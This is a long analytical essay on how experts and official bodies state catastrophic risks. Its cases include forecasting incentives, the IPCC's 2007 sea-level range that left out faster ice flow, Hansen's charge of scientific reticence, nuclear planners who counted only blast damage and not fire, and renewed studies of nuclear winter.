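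Objective evidence also made people more willing to warn. If everyone can see an asteroid approaching, they can't easily blame the astronomer who pointed it out, even if it misses. Unfortunately, the warnings that most need such evidence may lack it. For a new kind of pandemic or machine, an expert may have only a chain of arguments to offer, and the audience then has to rely on the expert's judgement.

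The third remedy is to state how likely the danger is. When the disaster did not happen, participants found warners who had stated its likelihood more trustworthy and less blameworthy than those who had not. This fits the Bayesian calculation, because someone who gave a 5% chance has not made a failed prediction.

It is less clear whether forecasters should express a low probability in numbers or words. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, found that when an unlikely event happened, forecasters lost the least credibility if they had used numbers, either a single figure or a range. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, reproduced this result in two experiments, but found that words were better for credibility when the event did not happen. Since most unlikely disasters don't happen, words will usually be better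 for the credibility of a person warning of one.

This doesn't contradict Caviola and colleagues, who compared a stated likelihood with none at all. But forecasters can't simply switch to words. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) found, across eight experiments with 4,150 people, that calling a climate risk "unlikely" makes it seem less widely agreed on and less firmly based on evidence. Low numbers also make forecasts seem less credible, even when a high number would mean the same thing. *Low Probability, Low Credibility* (Neto, Lewis and Caviola, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who tells a cancer patient either that they have a 9% chance of dying within five years or that they have a 91% chance of surviving. Announcing a 95% chance that no deadly virus will emerge could seem more credible than announcing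 a 5% chance that one will, but hardly anyone would hear it as a warning.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* suggests that warners bring some of the disapproval on themselves. It argues that listeners notice embarrassment, and take a concern more seriously if the speaker treats it as sensible and widely shared. The evidence is the author's experience of such conversations. Confidence might well reduce the ridicule a warner meets at first, but it could make the blame worse later if listeners mistake it for certainty that the disaster will happen.

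### Reasons to overstate a risk

Other incentives push experts towards estimates that are too high. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) note in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that a forecast of a war or volcanic eruption within a set period can prove right at any moment, but can prove wrong only when the period ends. People prefer earlier rewards, so forecasters have a reason to predict that the event will happen, since that could earn them credit sooner.

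In their model, a scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores earn rewards. Normally a forecaster does best under this rule by reporting exactly what they believe. Now let P be the believed probability that the event happens at all, E the part of P that falls in the early period, and r the extra weight the forecaster puts on an early reward. The best report becomes

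G = (P + rE) / (1 + rE).

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and values early rewards 25% more than late ones. The forecaster does best by reporting 33%. Reporting the true belief is again best if the forecaster is not impatient (r = 0) or there is no chance of an early result (E = 0).

Hoga and Lehmann tested the idea on Metaculus, an online platform where forecasters earn reputation points for accuracy. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as Ukraine cutting Russia's land bridge to Crimea before 2024. Their main analysis compared how each of 202 active forecasters answered the two types of question, adjusting for topic.

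For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on questions that could resolve early. On a limited set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as the theory predicts. This makes a general preference for dramatic answers a less likely explanation, but the study is observational, so other causes remain possible.

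The effect looks much weaker at the low probabilities typical of catastrophes. For events that happened 10% of the time, Hoga and Lehmann's regression implies average forecasts of about 14% for fixed-date questions and 15% for the others. At about 3% the gap disappears. The regression fits a straight line, which is a crude guide at such extremes. Most of the forecasts also covered less than a year, and the researchers expect more distortion over longer periods. Still, these data are better evidence that impatience leads people to inflate a 30% risk than that it leads them to inflate a 1% risk. Forecasts of rare events were too high on both kinds of question, which the researchers attribute to a common tendency to move answers towards 50%.

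Public attention adds to the incentive. Hoga and Lehmann describe the "forecaster's dilemma", a problem that Sebastian Lerch and colleagues analysed in 2017. People look for whoever predicted a financial crash or a pandemic after it happens, but they rarely check who predicted trouble after a quiet year, so someone who always forecasts calamity can seem more accurate than a skilled forecaster.

Hoga and Lehmann also think experts overestimate risks because people punish an unexpected failure more harshly than an unwarranted alarm. They state this as certain but do not test it. The claim is plausible for some jobs, and it conflicts with the two-threshold model only because that model includes no penalty for staying silent.

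### When each incentive wins

Let S be the punishment for having said nothing before a disaster. The warner now gains by speaking when

p > B / (B + K + S).

With equal blame and credit, the threshold depends on how S compares with the blame for a false alarm:

| Punishment for silence, as a multiple of blame for a false alarm | Probability above which warning pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 10% |
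| 98 | 1% |
| 998 | 0.1% |

In the vaccine example, where society should act above 1%, a punishment 98 times as large as the blame would make the warner's interest match society's. A smaller punishment leads to too few warnings, and a larger one to too many. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for real experts, but we can say who probably faces which incentive.

Dam operators and official weather forecasters have a duty to warn, and after a flood, investigators will check whether they did. Staying silent could therefore badly damage their reputations. A false alarm may only make people spend an evening away from home, so it does the forecaster or operator little harm, and they will tend to warn too often. An academic who privately thinks that a new technology might kill millions has no such duty. If they never mention it, there is no record of their silence, so they risk almost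 no blame for it. If they do mention it and governments spend billions on a disaster that never happens, they will be easy to blame.

Someone who predicts a disaster "this century" may die before anyone can prove them wrong. If this leads them to give blame a tenth of the weight they give credit, and silence carries no penalty, their threshold for warning falls from 50% to about 9%. But this assumes that critics wait for the deadline. Colleagues who consider the idea ridiculous will show it immediately, and taxpayers may complain as soon as the money is spent.

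Metaculus forecasters were also asked a question and had to choose a number, whereas most participants in the warning studies had to decide whether to raise an alarm or put their name to one. Both biases can therefore exist at once. Published forecasts may be too high on the questions people ask, while experts keep quiet about dangers nobody has asked them about.

Human extinction is the extreme case because nobody would survive to praise the people who warned or to punish those who didn't. K and S are therefore both zero, and the threshold rises to 100%. A forecaster who expects a score only if humanity survives does best by reporting a probability of zero. People who warn of extinction must therefore have motives other than their reputation after the event. Many presumably believe what they say and want to prevent extinction. Some may also win immediate approval from colleagues who share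 their fears. That approval doesn't depend on what happens later, so it could reward an exaggerated estimate as readily as an honest one.

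## How scientific panels word extreme outcomes

Governments get many of their risk estimates from panels of experts, who have to agree on a text. A scientist who would warn of a danger when writing alone may still sign a joint report that barely mentions it. Such a report can leave out the worst outcomes even when nobody on the panel is afraid to discuss them.

Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019), in *Discerning Experts*, studied how panels assessed acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They explain the basic problem in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. Most members of a panel may think the answer to a question lies between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts 1 to 10 as possible, so the panel reports that range. Suppose eight of ten members think all values from 1 to 10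 are equally likely, and the other two think the same of values from 1 to 100. Averaging their views gives about an 18% chance that the answer is above 10, but someone who saw only the agreed range would probably guess the chance was close to zero.

The same process would also remove an unusually low estimate. It makes a danger look smaller only if the panel disagrees mainly about how bad things could get. Such disagreement is common with catastrophes, because the damage can't be less than zero but could be many times the usual estimate.

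Panels also miss extreme outcomes when they leave out processes that nobody can model well. An omitted process counts as zero in the total. If that process could greatly increase the damage but barely reduce it, the total will probably be too low even if the rest of the calculation is right. Worries about reputation have a similar effect. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that many scientists expect to lose credibility if they overestimate a threat but not if they underestimate it. Many also call low estimates "conservative", much as Fermi did in 1939.

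### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise global sea level by 3–6 m over a few centuries to a few millennia. The ice sheet rests on bedrock well below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold back its glaciers. Warm seawater can thin these shelves until they break up, which lets the glaciers flow faster into the sea. When the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula suddenly collapsed, glaciers sped up far inland.

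In the decade before the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007), researchers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their models predicted. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options that the IPCC had. The panel could use the models and warn readers about their flaws, give several rough estimates from simpler methods, or call its figure a probable lower bound. It chose the fourth option, which was to calculate everything else and assume that the ice would keep flowing at its recent rate.

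For the scenario with the most warming, the central estimates of sea-level rise by about 2095 were:

| Cause | Rise |
|---|---|
| Seawater expanding as it warms | 28 cm |
| Melting glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica | 12 cm |
| Melting minus snowfall on the two ice sheets | −3 cm |
| Faster ice flow, held at its 1993–2003 rate | 3 cm |
| Total | 40 cm |

Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation to the IPCC, gave this breakdown in 2007 on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. The Greenland and Antarctic terms cancel out, so together the ice sheets add nothing to the total sea-level rise. Allowing for uncertainty, the range was 26–59 cm for this scenario and 18–59 cm across all six scenarios.

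The relevant chapter of IPCC (2007) also considered two alternatives to constant flow. If the recent acceleration was temporary, the rise would be 2 cm smaller. If the flow increased in step with global temperature, the upper bound would be 10–20 cm higher. The authors wrote that they could not judge how likely any of the three assumptions was, but they used only constant flow for the main range, which therefore left out a possible increase much larger than the possible reduction.

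The IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* labelled its sea-level projections as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It added that larger values could not be ruled out, and that scientists knew too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound. Many journalists quoted the top figure of 59 cm anyway. Some reported that the IPCC had lowered its maximum from the 88 cm of 2001, although the older figure had included an allowance for uncertain ice flow in Greenland.

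Rahmstorf also pointed out that the IPCC's temperature projections accounted for warming reducing the carbon dioxide that land and oceans absorb, but its sea-level projections did not. He thought this could add roughly 15 cm. Adding that and another 20 cm for faster ice flow raises the upper end from 59 cm to 94 cm. He concluded that nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre, though he was not predicting one.

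Changes between the IPCC's final draft of October 2006 and the approved summary suggest that government approval, which is given line by line, strengthened the scientists' wording. The draft said that the projections were smaller than in 2001. It put the possible addition from faster ice flow at 10–25% of the central estimate, or 4–11 cm in the warmest scenario. The approved summary dropped the comparison with 2001, raised the addition to 10–20 cm and added a warning about larger values. The German delegation also proposed taking ice flow out of the table, which would have lowered the numbers slightly but made clear what they left out. Nobody supported the proposal, partly because the authors could not recalculate the ranges quickly.

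### Was the panel too cautious?

Several authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. Some newer ways of estimating ice loss had not yet passed peer review. Richard Alley, a lead author, recalled that lots of people had wanted the panel to extrapolate, but he said "we dug our heels in" because the panel didn't know enough to give an answer.

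Brysse and colleagues object that the panel chose a less alarming option than the alternatives. That may not be true of every alternative. Ice changed too slowly in existing models, so relying on them would presumably have given an even lower figure. It is harder to see why the panel didn't call its range a probable lower bound, which would have needed no new calculations.

Oppenheimer and colleagues describe how the panel's disagreement affected its wording on West Antarctica. Nearly all the experts agreed that warming put the ice sheet at risk. Some thought it would disintegrate only in the distant future, others thought it might do so sooner, and some thought the data were too weak for any estimate. But everyone agreed that if it didn't disintegrate soon, it probably would in the long run, so the panel reported a long-term risk. Oppenheimer and colleagues consider the resulting estimates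 almost certainly too low.

However, research published at the time was only slightly more alarming than the panel's projection. Garner and colleagues (2018) compiled projections of sea-level rise this century from over 70 studies. Among studies that gave several estimates, the highest estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 m in the 1980s, from 0.6 to 0.9 m in 2007, and from 0.5 to 2.5 m after 2013. The panel's 59 cm was therefore just below the 2007 range. Garner and colleagues found that individual studies generally had higher upper projections than the IPCC. They suggest that consensus may make panels cautious, but also that the IPCC and the studies may report different percentiles.

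The IPCC has since changed how it presents extreme outcomes. Its 2021 assessment states that a sea level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions, according to RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*. A dashed line on the main graph shows this possibility, according to an IPCC data page. The IPCC still kept it outside the likely range because it had little confidence in projections of the processes involved. It made a similar decision in 2007, but the 2021 assessment gives a number for the extreme case that coastal planners can use. Another study, van de Wal (2022), put the high-end estimate for 2100 at up to 1.6 m under strong warming.

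### Hansen on reticence

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, thought the problem went beyond the IPCC. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he describes being questioned in court by a lawyer for car manufacturers. The lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed with his statement that seas would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't think of one, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by email.

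Hansen suspected a "John Mercer effect", named after the scientist who warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this warning alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, and he believed that those who urged caution got more research money. He also said that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels.

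These stories are weak evidence of a general pattern, and Hansen conceded that he could not see how to prove one. His best example comes from a conference in the late 1980s, soon after he told Congress that human-made warming had begun. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that most of them would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Nobody held such a ballot, but if the participants were right about their colleagues, many of those present believed more than they would say in public.

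Hansen's own sea-level figure shows why colleagues might hesitate for better reasons. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. The total by 2095 is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm,

or about 5 m, half of it in the last ten years. If each doubling took 20 years, the total would be only about 52 cm. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove the ten-year figure, though he was confident that it was far better than assuming a straight line. He returned to the example in *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011), which acknowledges that 5 m disagrees with all other projections.

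The next few years should be a good test of the ten-year doubling. It implies that the ice sheets alone will raise the sea by about 4 mm a year between 2025 and 2035. Since 2018, all causes together have raised it by about 3.8 mm a year.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues generalised Hansen's complaint into the hypothesis that scientists "err on the side of least drama", meaning that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. They argue that the fear of being wrong, which Hansen had emphasised, would not alone bias errors in one direction, since a scientist can also be wrong by predicting too little.

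Brysse and colleagues think scientists understate dramatic findings because they value restraint, detachment and scepticism, and a dramatic claim provokes emotions that feel out of place. Statistical conventions also encourage caution, because researchers usually guard more against reporting an effect that isn't real than against missing one that is. Brysse and colleagues argue that attacks from climate sceptics can't be the whole cause, because geologists reacted the same way to the idea that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and in that debate they had no industry or political party to fear. The palaeontologist Dale Russell remarked that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused the least astonishment.

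Their main example of outside pressure concerns the ozone layer. In January 1992, NASA scientists measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide, which destroys ozone, above the Arctic. In February the agency warned that a large ozone hole could open there that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, so the clouds on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. Even a scientist at another federal agency implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

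Brysse and colleagues say that the underlying science was not wrong, and the Arctic did lose ozone on that scale in the winter of 2010–11. The critics judged the warning by its outcome. The case is mixed evidence of underreporting, because the scientists were punished for a dramatic forecast but had been willing to make one. The spokesman's remark suggests that NASA became more cautious about publicity, not that it lowered its estimates.

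The interviews give more direct evidence. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought that each one had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He linked this partly to industry attacks on Ben Santer, lead author on the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity. But both men were describing other people's beliefs as well as their own, and nobody has published a count of how many authors privately expected worse outcomes.

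*Discerning Experts* extends the argument to panels on acid rain and ozone. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no fraud or deliberate manipulation, and little reason to doubt the assessments overall, but they did find the same tendency to underestimate as in the West Antarctic case. The choice of panel members can contribute to this tendency. Organisers of some early ozone assessments left out scientists who had taken political positions, because they feared that readers would think the results biased. Those left out included F. Sherwood Rowland, who later shared a Nobel Prize for working out how the ozone layer is damaged. The decision also removed people who were especially worried and knew the subject very well.

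All four people who wrote the 2013 paper also worked on the book, so the two are not independent evidence. Three cases are also too few to show how often panels underestimate. The authors say that the demand for consensus does not always lead to low estimates, and that finding out whether it did in a particular case requires examining that case closely.

### Schmidt's objection

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the evidence that scientists err on the side of least drama "weak tea". He thinks the ice-sheet and ozone cases show that scientists prefer numbers to qualitative arguments and that they should state the conditions on which a forecast depends, and neither point requires scientists to be averse to drama.

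Schmidt also points out that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. Some forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve, and others predicted in 2008 that the world was about to cool. Schmidt criticised the sea-ice forecasts because they had no physical basis, but he objects to the idea that such critics are simply timid. He was willing to make dramatic predictions when the evidence was good, and he and his colleagues had made one of Arctic ozone loss in 2005 that proved skilful. He also cites a striking claim about collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica, which the researchers later moderated after better statistical analysis.

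Rahmstorf replied in the comments that such predictions are exceptions. He thought that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one, that colleagues ridicule those who speak out, and that consensus writing favours statements every contributor can accept.

Schmidt's examples are stronger evidence against the claim about scientific values than against the claim about panels. If detachment and restraint were strong enough to bias a whole field, individual scientists should rarely make dramatic forecasts. But his examples all come from individuals or small groups, and Brysse and colleagues suspected that the effect was stronger in panels. His preferred explanation, a bias towards what scientists can quantify, would also lead a panel to leave a poorly understood danger out of its numbers. He and his opponents disagree more about the cause of the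 2007 range than about its effect on readers.

### Track records

If panels consistently play down climate change, outcomes should regularly be worse than they predicted. Brysse and colleagues compiled several comparisons of predictions with outcomes. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise less than 2 mm a year, but it rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models used for the 2007 assessment. But the IPCC overestimated both warming and sea-level rise in its first report, in 1990.

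Thirteen years is a short period for testing a projection, and the 2007 assessment noted that natural variation might account for about 1 mm a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003, which would be most of the gap. In a longer comparison, published in *Earth's Future* in 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and three colleagues checked a 1996 IPCC projection against three decades of satellite measurements. The IPCC had expected almost 8 cm of sea-level rise and the satellites measured 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

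That is an impressive result for such crude models, but it was partly luck. The projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions by more than 1 cm. The ice sheets were the largest source of error, and the 2007 authors would later find them the hardest part to model.

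More recent projections have also matched observations well. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* found that the IPCC's 2013 projections agreed closely with observations for 2007–2018. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found good agreement across 96% of the ocean's area. Regional projections tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water, the opposite of the error in the 1996 report.

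The IPCC's reports since 1990 had projected that the world would warm by 0.15–0.3 °C per decade between 1990 and 2005. It warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade, slightly below the middle of that range. Arctic temperatures fit the least-drama hypothesis better. Oreskes reports in Scientific American's *Why Scientists Got the Fast Pace of Arctic Warming Wrong* that the Arctic has warmed nearly four times as fast as the whole Earth since 1979, a difference that few models predicted. In one large and respected set of simulations, no run produced as much warming as scientists observed.

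| Quantity | How projections compared with observations |
|---|---|
| Warming and sea-level rise in the 1990 report | Too high |
| Global warming, 1990–2005 | About right |
| Sea-level rise over 30 years, from the 1996 report | About right, slightly low |
| Ice-sheet contribution in the same report | Too low |
| Sea-level rise in the 2013 report, for 2007–2018 | About right |
| Arctic sea-ice loss up to 2007 | Too low |
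| Arctic warming since 1979 | Too low in most models |

The underestimates mostly involve ice, where feedbacks can speed up change and models are poor. That pattern suggests missing physics at least as much as a general dislike of drama, since such a dislike should have lowered the temperature projections too. Oreskes suggests that scientists may unconsciously make their models too mild because they fear accusations of exaggeration. She offers no direct evidence of this, and she acknowledges that sparse measurements or different definitions of the Arctic might explain some of the gap. She is not reticent herself, and warns that a rapid release of the carbon in frozen ground could cause a runaway greenhouse effect. Schmidt, by contrast, had ruled out any imminent methane release large enough to seriously affect the global climate.

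None of these comparisons can test the extreme outcomes that panels are most likely to leave out, because a few decades would probably pass without a sudden ice-sheet collapse even if the danger were real. Törnqvist's result is therefore good evidence against a large general bias in sea-level projections, but it is little help in judging whether 59 cm was a fair upper figure for the 2090s.

Spratt's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* (2025), cites Hansen, Brysse and colleagues, and Kemp and colleagues' paper on catastrophic warming, but not Schmidt. It appeared in March 2025, five months before Törnqvist's comparison. According to ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), a paper published in a Royal Society journal in April 2026 argues that models still cannot adequately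 represent some ice-sheet processes, so projections may be too low. If emissions follow present trends, planning for at least 1 m of sea-level rise this century may be necessary.

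## How official bodies leave known dangers out of their estimates

The IPCC told readers that its 2007 range for sea-level rise left out faster ice flow. Other official bodies have relied on figures that omit a danger their own staff knew about, without disclosing the omission.

### Blast without fire

American officials have known since 1945 that nuclear weapons start enormous fires. The Hiroshima bomb, with the force of 15,000 tons of TNT, burned out 4.4 square miles of the city within hours. Yet for decades the officials who planned nuclear strikes calculated only the damage from blast. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, investigated why in her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire* and summarised her findings in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005).

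A nuclear explosion over a city lights a huge number of fires at once. They merge and heat a vast volume of air, which rises and draws in hurricane-force winds from the edges. Physicists call this a mass fire, and Eden writes that nobody inside it would survive. She concludes that for weapons of about 100 kilotons or more, fire would usually cause damage two to five times farther out than blast. If both areas are roughly circular, fire would damage 4 to 25 times as much area.

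Eden's explanation begins before the Second World War, when American air planners set out to destroy specific installations with high explosives and so focused on studying blast. That emphasis remained even after the US burned Japanese cities. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey recorded the fire damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in detail, but treated it as a nuisance that made blast damage harder to measure.

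The question then determined who worked on it. Civil engineers such as Nathan Newmark helped develop the system that planners still used decades later to predict damage to targets. They knew how structures respond to pressure but not how cities burn, and nobody brought in comparable experts on fire.

Nuclear tests widened the gap. John Lewis, who planned several of them for the Defense Department, recalls that engineers tested thermal ignition separately so that fire and blast would not affect each other. They also mostly tested idealised structures instead of buildings like those in Japan. Lewis (2005) writes in *Book Review on Fire* that fire damage "faded in importance" as these results replaced the Japanese data. He thinks his colleagues fell into a sort of "group-think".

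By then the habit sustained itself. Analysts had learned over many years to predict blast but had not done the same for fire, so they came to think of fire as inherently unpredictable. Eden calls this kind of shared outlook an organisational frame. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, quotes her definition, which includes what an organisation counts as a problem, how it represents the problem and what solutions it will allow.

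Some insiders objected. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote that planners had neglected fire and might therefore be asking for more weapons than they needed. In the late 1970s, the government began funding a small team under the physicist Harold Brode to find a way to predict fire damage. By the early 1990s, Brode's team and military planners had tested a method for predicting damage from fire and blast together, first on 50 example targets and then on 300. The government nearly adopted it in early 1991 but had shelved it by the end of the year. The Cold War was over, and senior officers were not persuaded the change was necessary or feasible. When Eden checked in October 2004, the strategic war plan still didn't count fire as a way of destroying its targets.

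### Zimmerman's objections

In a 2005 review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman accused her of inventing a government conspiracy to hide the horror of nuclear fire, where he saw only overworked people and ordinary inertia. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that she had argued against that kind of explanation. Lewis and Brode, who spent their careers studying weapons effects, also saw no conspiracy. Zimmerman then conceded that perhaps he should not have said she saw one. His explanation of inertia is quite close to her organisational frame, so they had little left to disagree about on this point.

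His technical objection concerned the book's opening example, a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Blast reaches farthest from a fairly high explosion, so a low one makes fire look more important by comparison. Zimmerman had misstated the size and height of the bomb in his review. He apologised in the same exchange, but said the correct figures made his case stronger. By the standard rule, two explosions have comparable blast effects if their heights are in proportion to the cube roots of their yields. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet, so the matching height for 300 kilotons is

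1,800 × (300/15)^(1/3) ≈ 4,900 feet.

Brode replied in his own letter that 1,500 feet was not unreasonable for this target. The Pentagon has several underground levels, and a low explosion would put enough pressure on the building to do much to collapse it. Brode's height would be better than Zimmerman's for destroying a strong building, but worse for flattening a city. The example may therefore exaggerate how much farther fire reaches than blast in a typical attack. But Eden's range of two to five times has other support, including a Defense Nuclear Agency guide for staff officers.

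Zimmerman also pointed out that blast destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire did. If he is right about the book's map, this is a fair criticism of how the book presents Hiroshima, but Eden's range applies to much larger bombs. Zimmerman described weapons above roughly 100 kilotons as mainly useful for starting fires. If that is correct, planners left out the main effect of their largest weapons, a worse omission than his review suggests.

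Zimmerman's best defence of the planners is that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires before the 1980s. This excuses much of the omission in the early decades, though Brode thought planners could have included fire as early as 1948. It doesn't explain what happened after Brode's team had a working method. Zimmerman himself noted that the targeting agencies did not change for five decades, and he quoted Vice Admiral Michael Colley's remark, from Eden's book, that "fire is gravy".

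Eden's claim that fire is as predictable as blast is less well supported. Predictions of blast range can be off by up to 30% even in open terrain, but a separate group of fire researchers had long argued that firestorms could not be predicted at all. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden says she found Brode and the physicist Theodore Postol convincing and decided to treat the science as settled, although she knew they might turn out to be wrong. Nearly twenty years later, a committee of the US National Academies still found that fire models often fail to predict how fires spread. It also found that the blast wave's effect on fires was poorly understood, since the wave can blow out flames but also leave smouldering rubble that starts new ones. The figure of two to five times is therefore better treated as a serious estimate than as an established fact.

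Uncertainty about how far a fire will spread doesn't justify assuming that it won't spread at all. Whether leaving fire out of an estimate is cautious depends on what the estimate is for. A planner who must be certain of destroying a target can sensibly ignore damage that might not happen. But he will then ask for more weapons, which Eden thinks contributed to arsenals of tens of thousands of warheads. An estimate of how many people will die, however, needs to include fire. In May 2002, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, American officials wanted to warn both governments what a nuclear exchange would do. The intelligence estimate prepared for this purpose put the dead at 12 million, but it followed the war planners' convention of counting only blast, which made the warning too mild.

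Hughes suggests another motive, that officials found firestorms too horrible to think about or feared that the public would. Eden had looked for this and found no particular sensitivity about fire among the military and no fear that the calculations would become public, though she allows that research on more senior officers might find more. For now, the history of tools and training explains more, including why officials kept funding research on fire that they never included in the plan.

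### The lapse after 1988

Soot from burning cities could also block sunlight for years and ruin harvests in countries far from the war if enough of it reached the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. Researchers in the 1980s called this nuclear winter. In 1988 the United Nations published a study of the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war, and it has not published another since.

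*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) attributes many scientists' and policymakers' loss of interest in the subject for nearly two decades mainly to the end of the Cold War and to treaties that cut the number of weapons. University and civilian government researchers took the question up again in 2007, but the Defense Department's assessments continued to cover only "prompt military effects" such as blast and local fallout. The smaller risk of war was a reason to worry less about its effects, but thousands of weapons remained and famine was still possible.

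Scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would be. Ross finds that those at universities and civilian laboratories generally expect drastic effects, while those at the laboratories that design American weapons generally doubt them. He thinks the weapons laboratories' interests influence their judgement, since a war that starves the attacker's own population is hard to present as a credible threat. But he acknowledges that the scientists who first raised the possibility of nuclear winter were not politically neutral either, and the split by employer doesn't show which side is right about the physics.

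Congress ordered a new review in 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee followed the chain of effects from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and economies. It described four possible attacks, using 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It ran no models of its own and did not connect any of the four attacks to an outcome, because it found too much uncertainty at every step. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

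Some of the National Academies study's advice would lower future estimates. Committee members advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than now exist, and some assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. But gaps in the research could mean existing estimates are too low. For example, hardly anyone has studied how the smoke would affect air quality and health.

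Declining to give a number was honest, but it creates a problem for anyone who has to add up the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a war has a one-in-four chance of sending up enough soot to starve 2 billion people, and otherwise causes no famine. The most likely number of famine deaths is zero, but the average is 500 million. An official who leaves famine out of the estimate until scientists agree on it is in effect counting zero deaths from it.

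### The 2024 vote and the new panel

Ireland and New Zealand proposed that the United Nations study the effects of nuclear war again. On 1 November 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the plan by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that China voted in favour and the other five nuclear-armed states abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).

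In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, the British ambassador, Riley, said that the world had "long been aware of the facts" and pointed out that governments had acknowledged the possible devastation in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Later that month, a minister told Parliament that research was already abundant and that the purpose of the panel was unclear (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2024).

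Britain was right that nobody needs a new panel to learn that nuclear war would be terrible. But abundant research had not settled whether much soot would rise high enough to cool the planet, which could determine whether a war caused a regional disaster or a worldwide famine. The National Academies found that studies conflict on this question. A better argument against the panel is that it may not settle the question either, since much of its work is to review the same studies.

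Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, thinks the governments that opposed the study know how destructive their weapons are and don't want the public to know. It also says France and Britain reportedly lobbied other NATO members to vote against the study. The votes don't establish that motive. The United States, for instance, abstained even though Congress had already ordered its own public study.

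Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025, according to *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). They include a physician who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and a scientist from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, so the panel at least brings together people from institutions that usually work apart. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told governments in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) that it had formed three working groups. The first covers the physical effects of explosions, explicitly including fires. The second covers direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and the third covers the wider damage to economies and governments.

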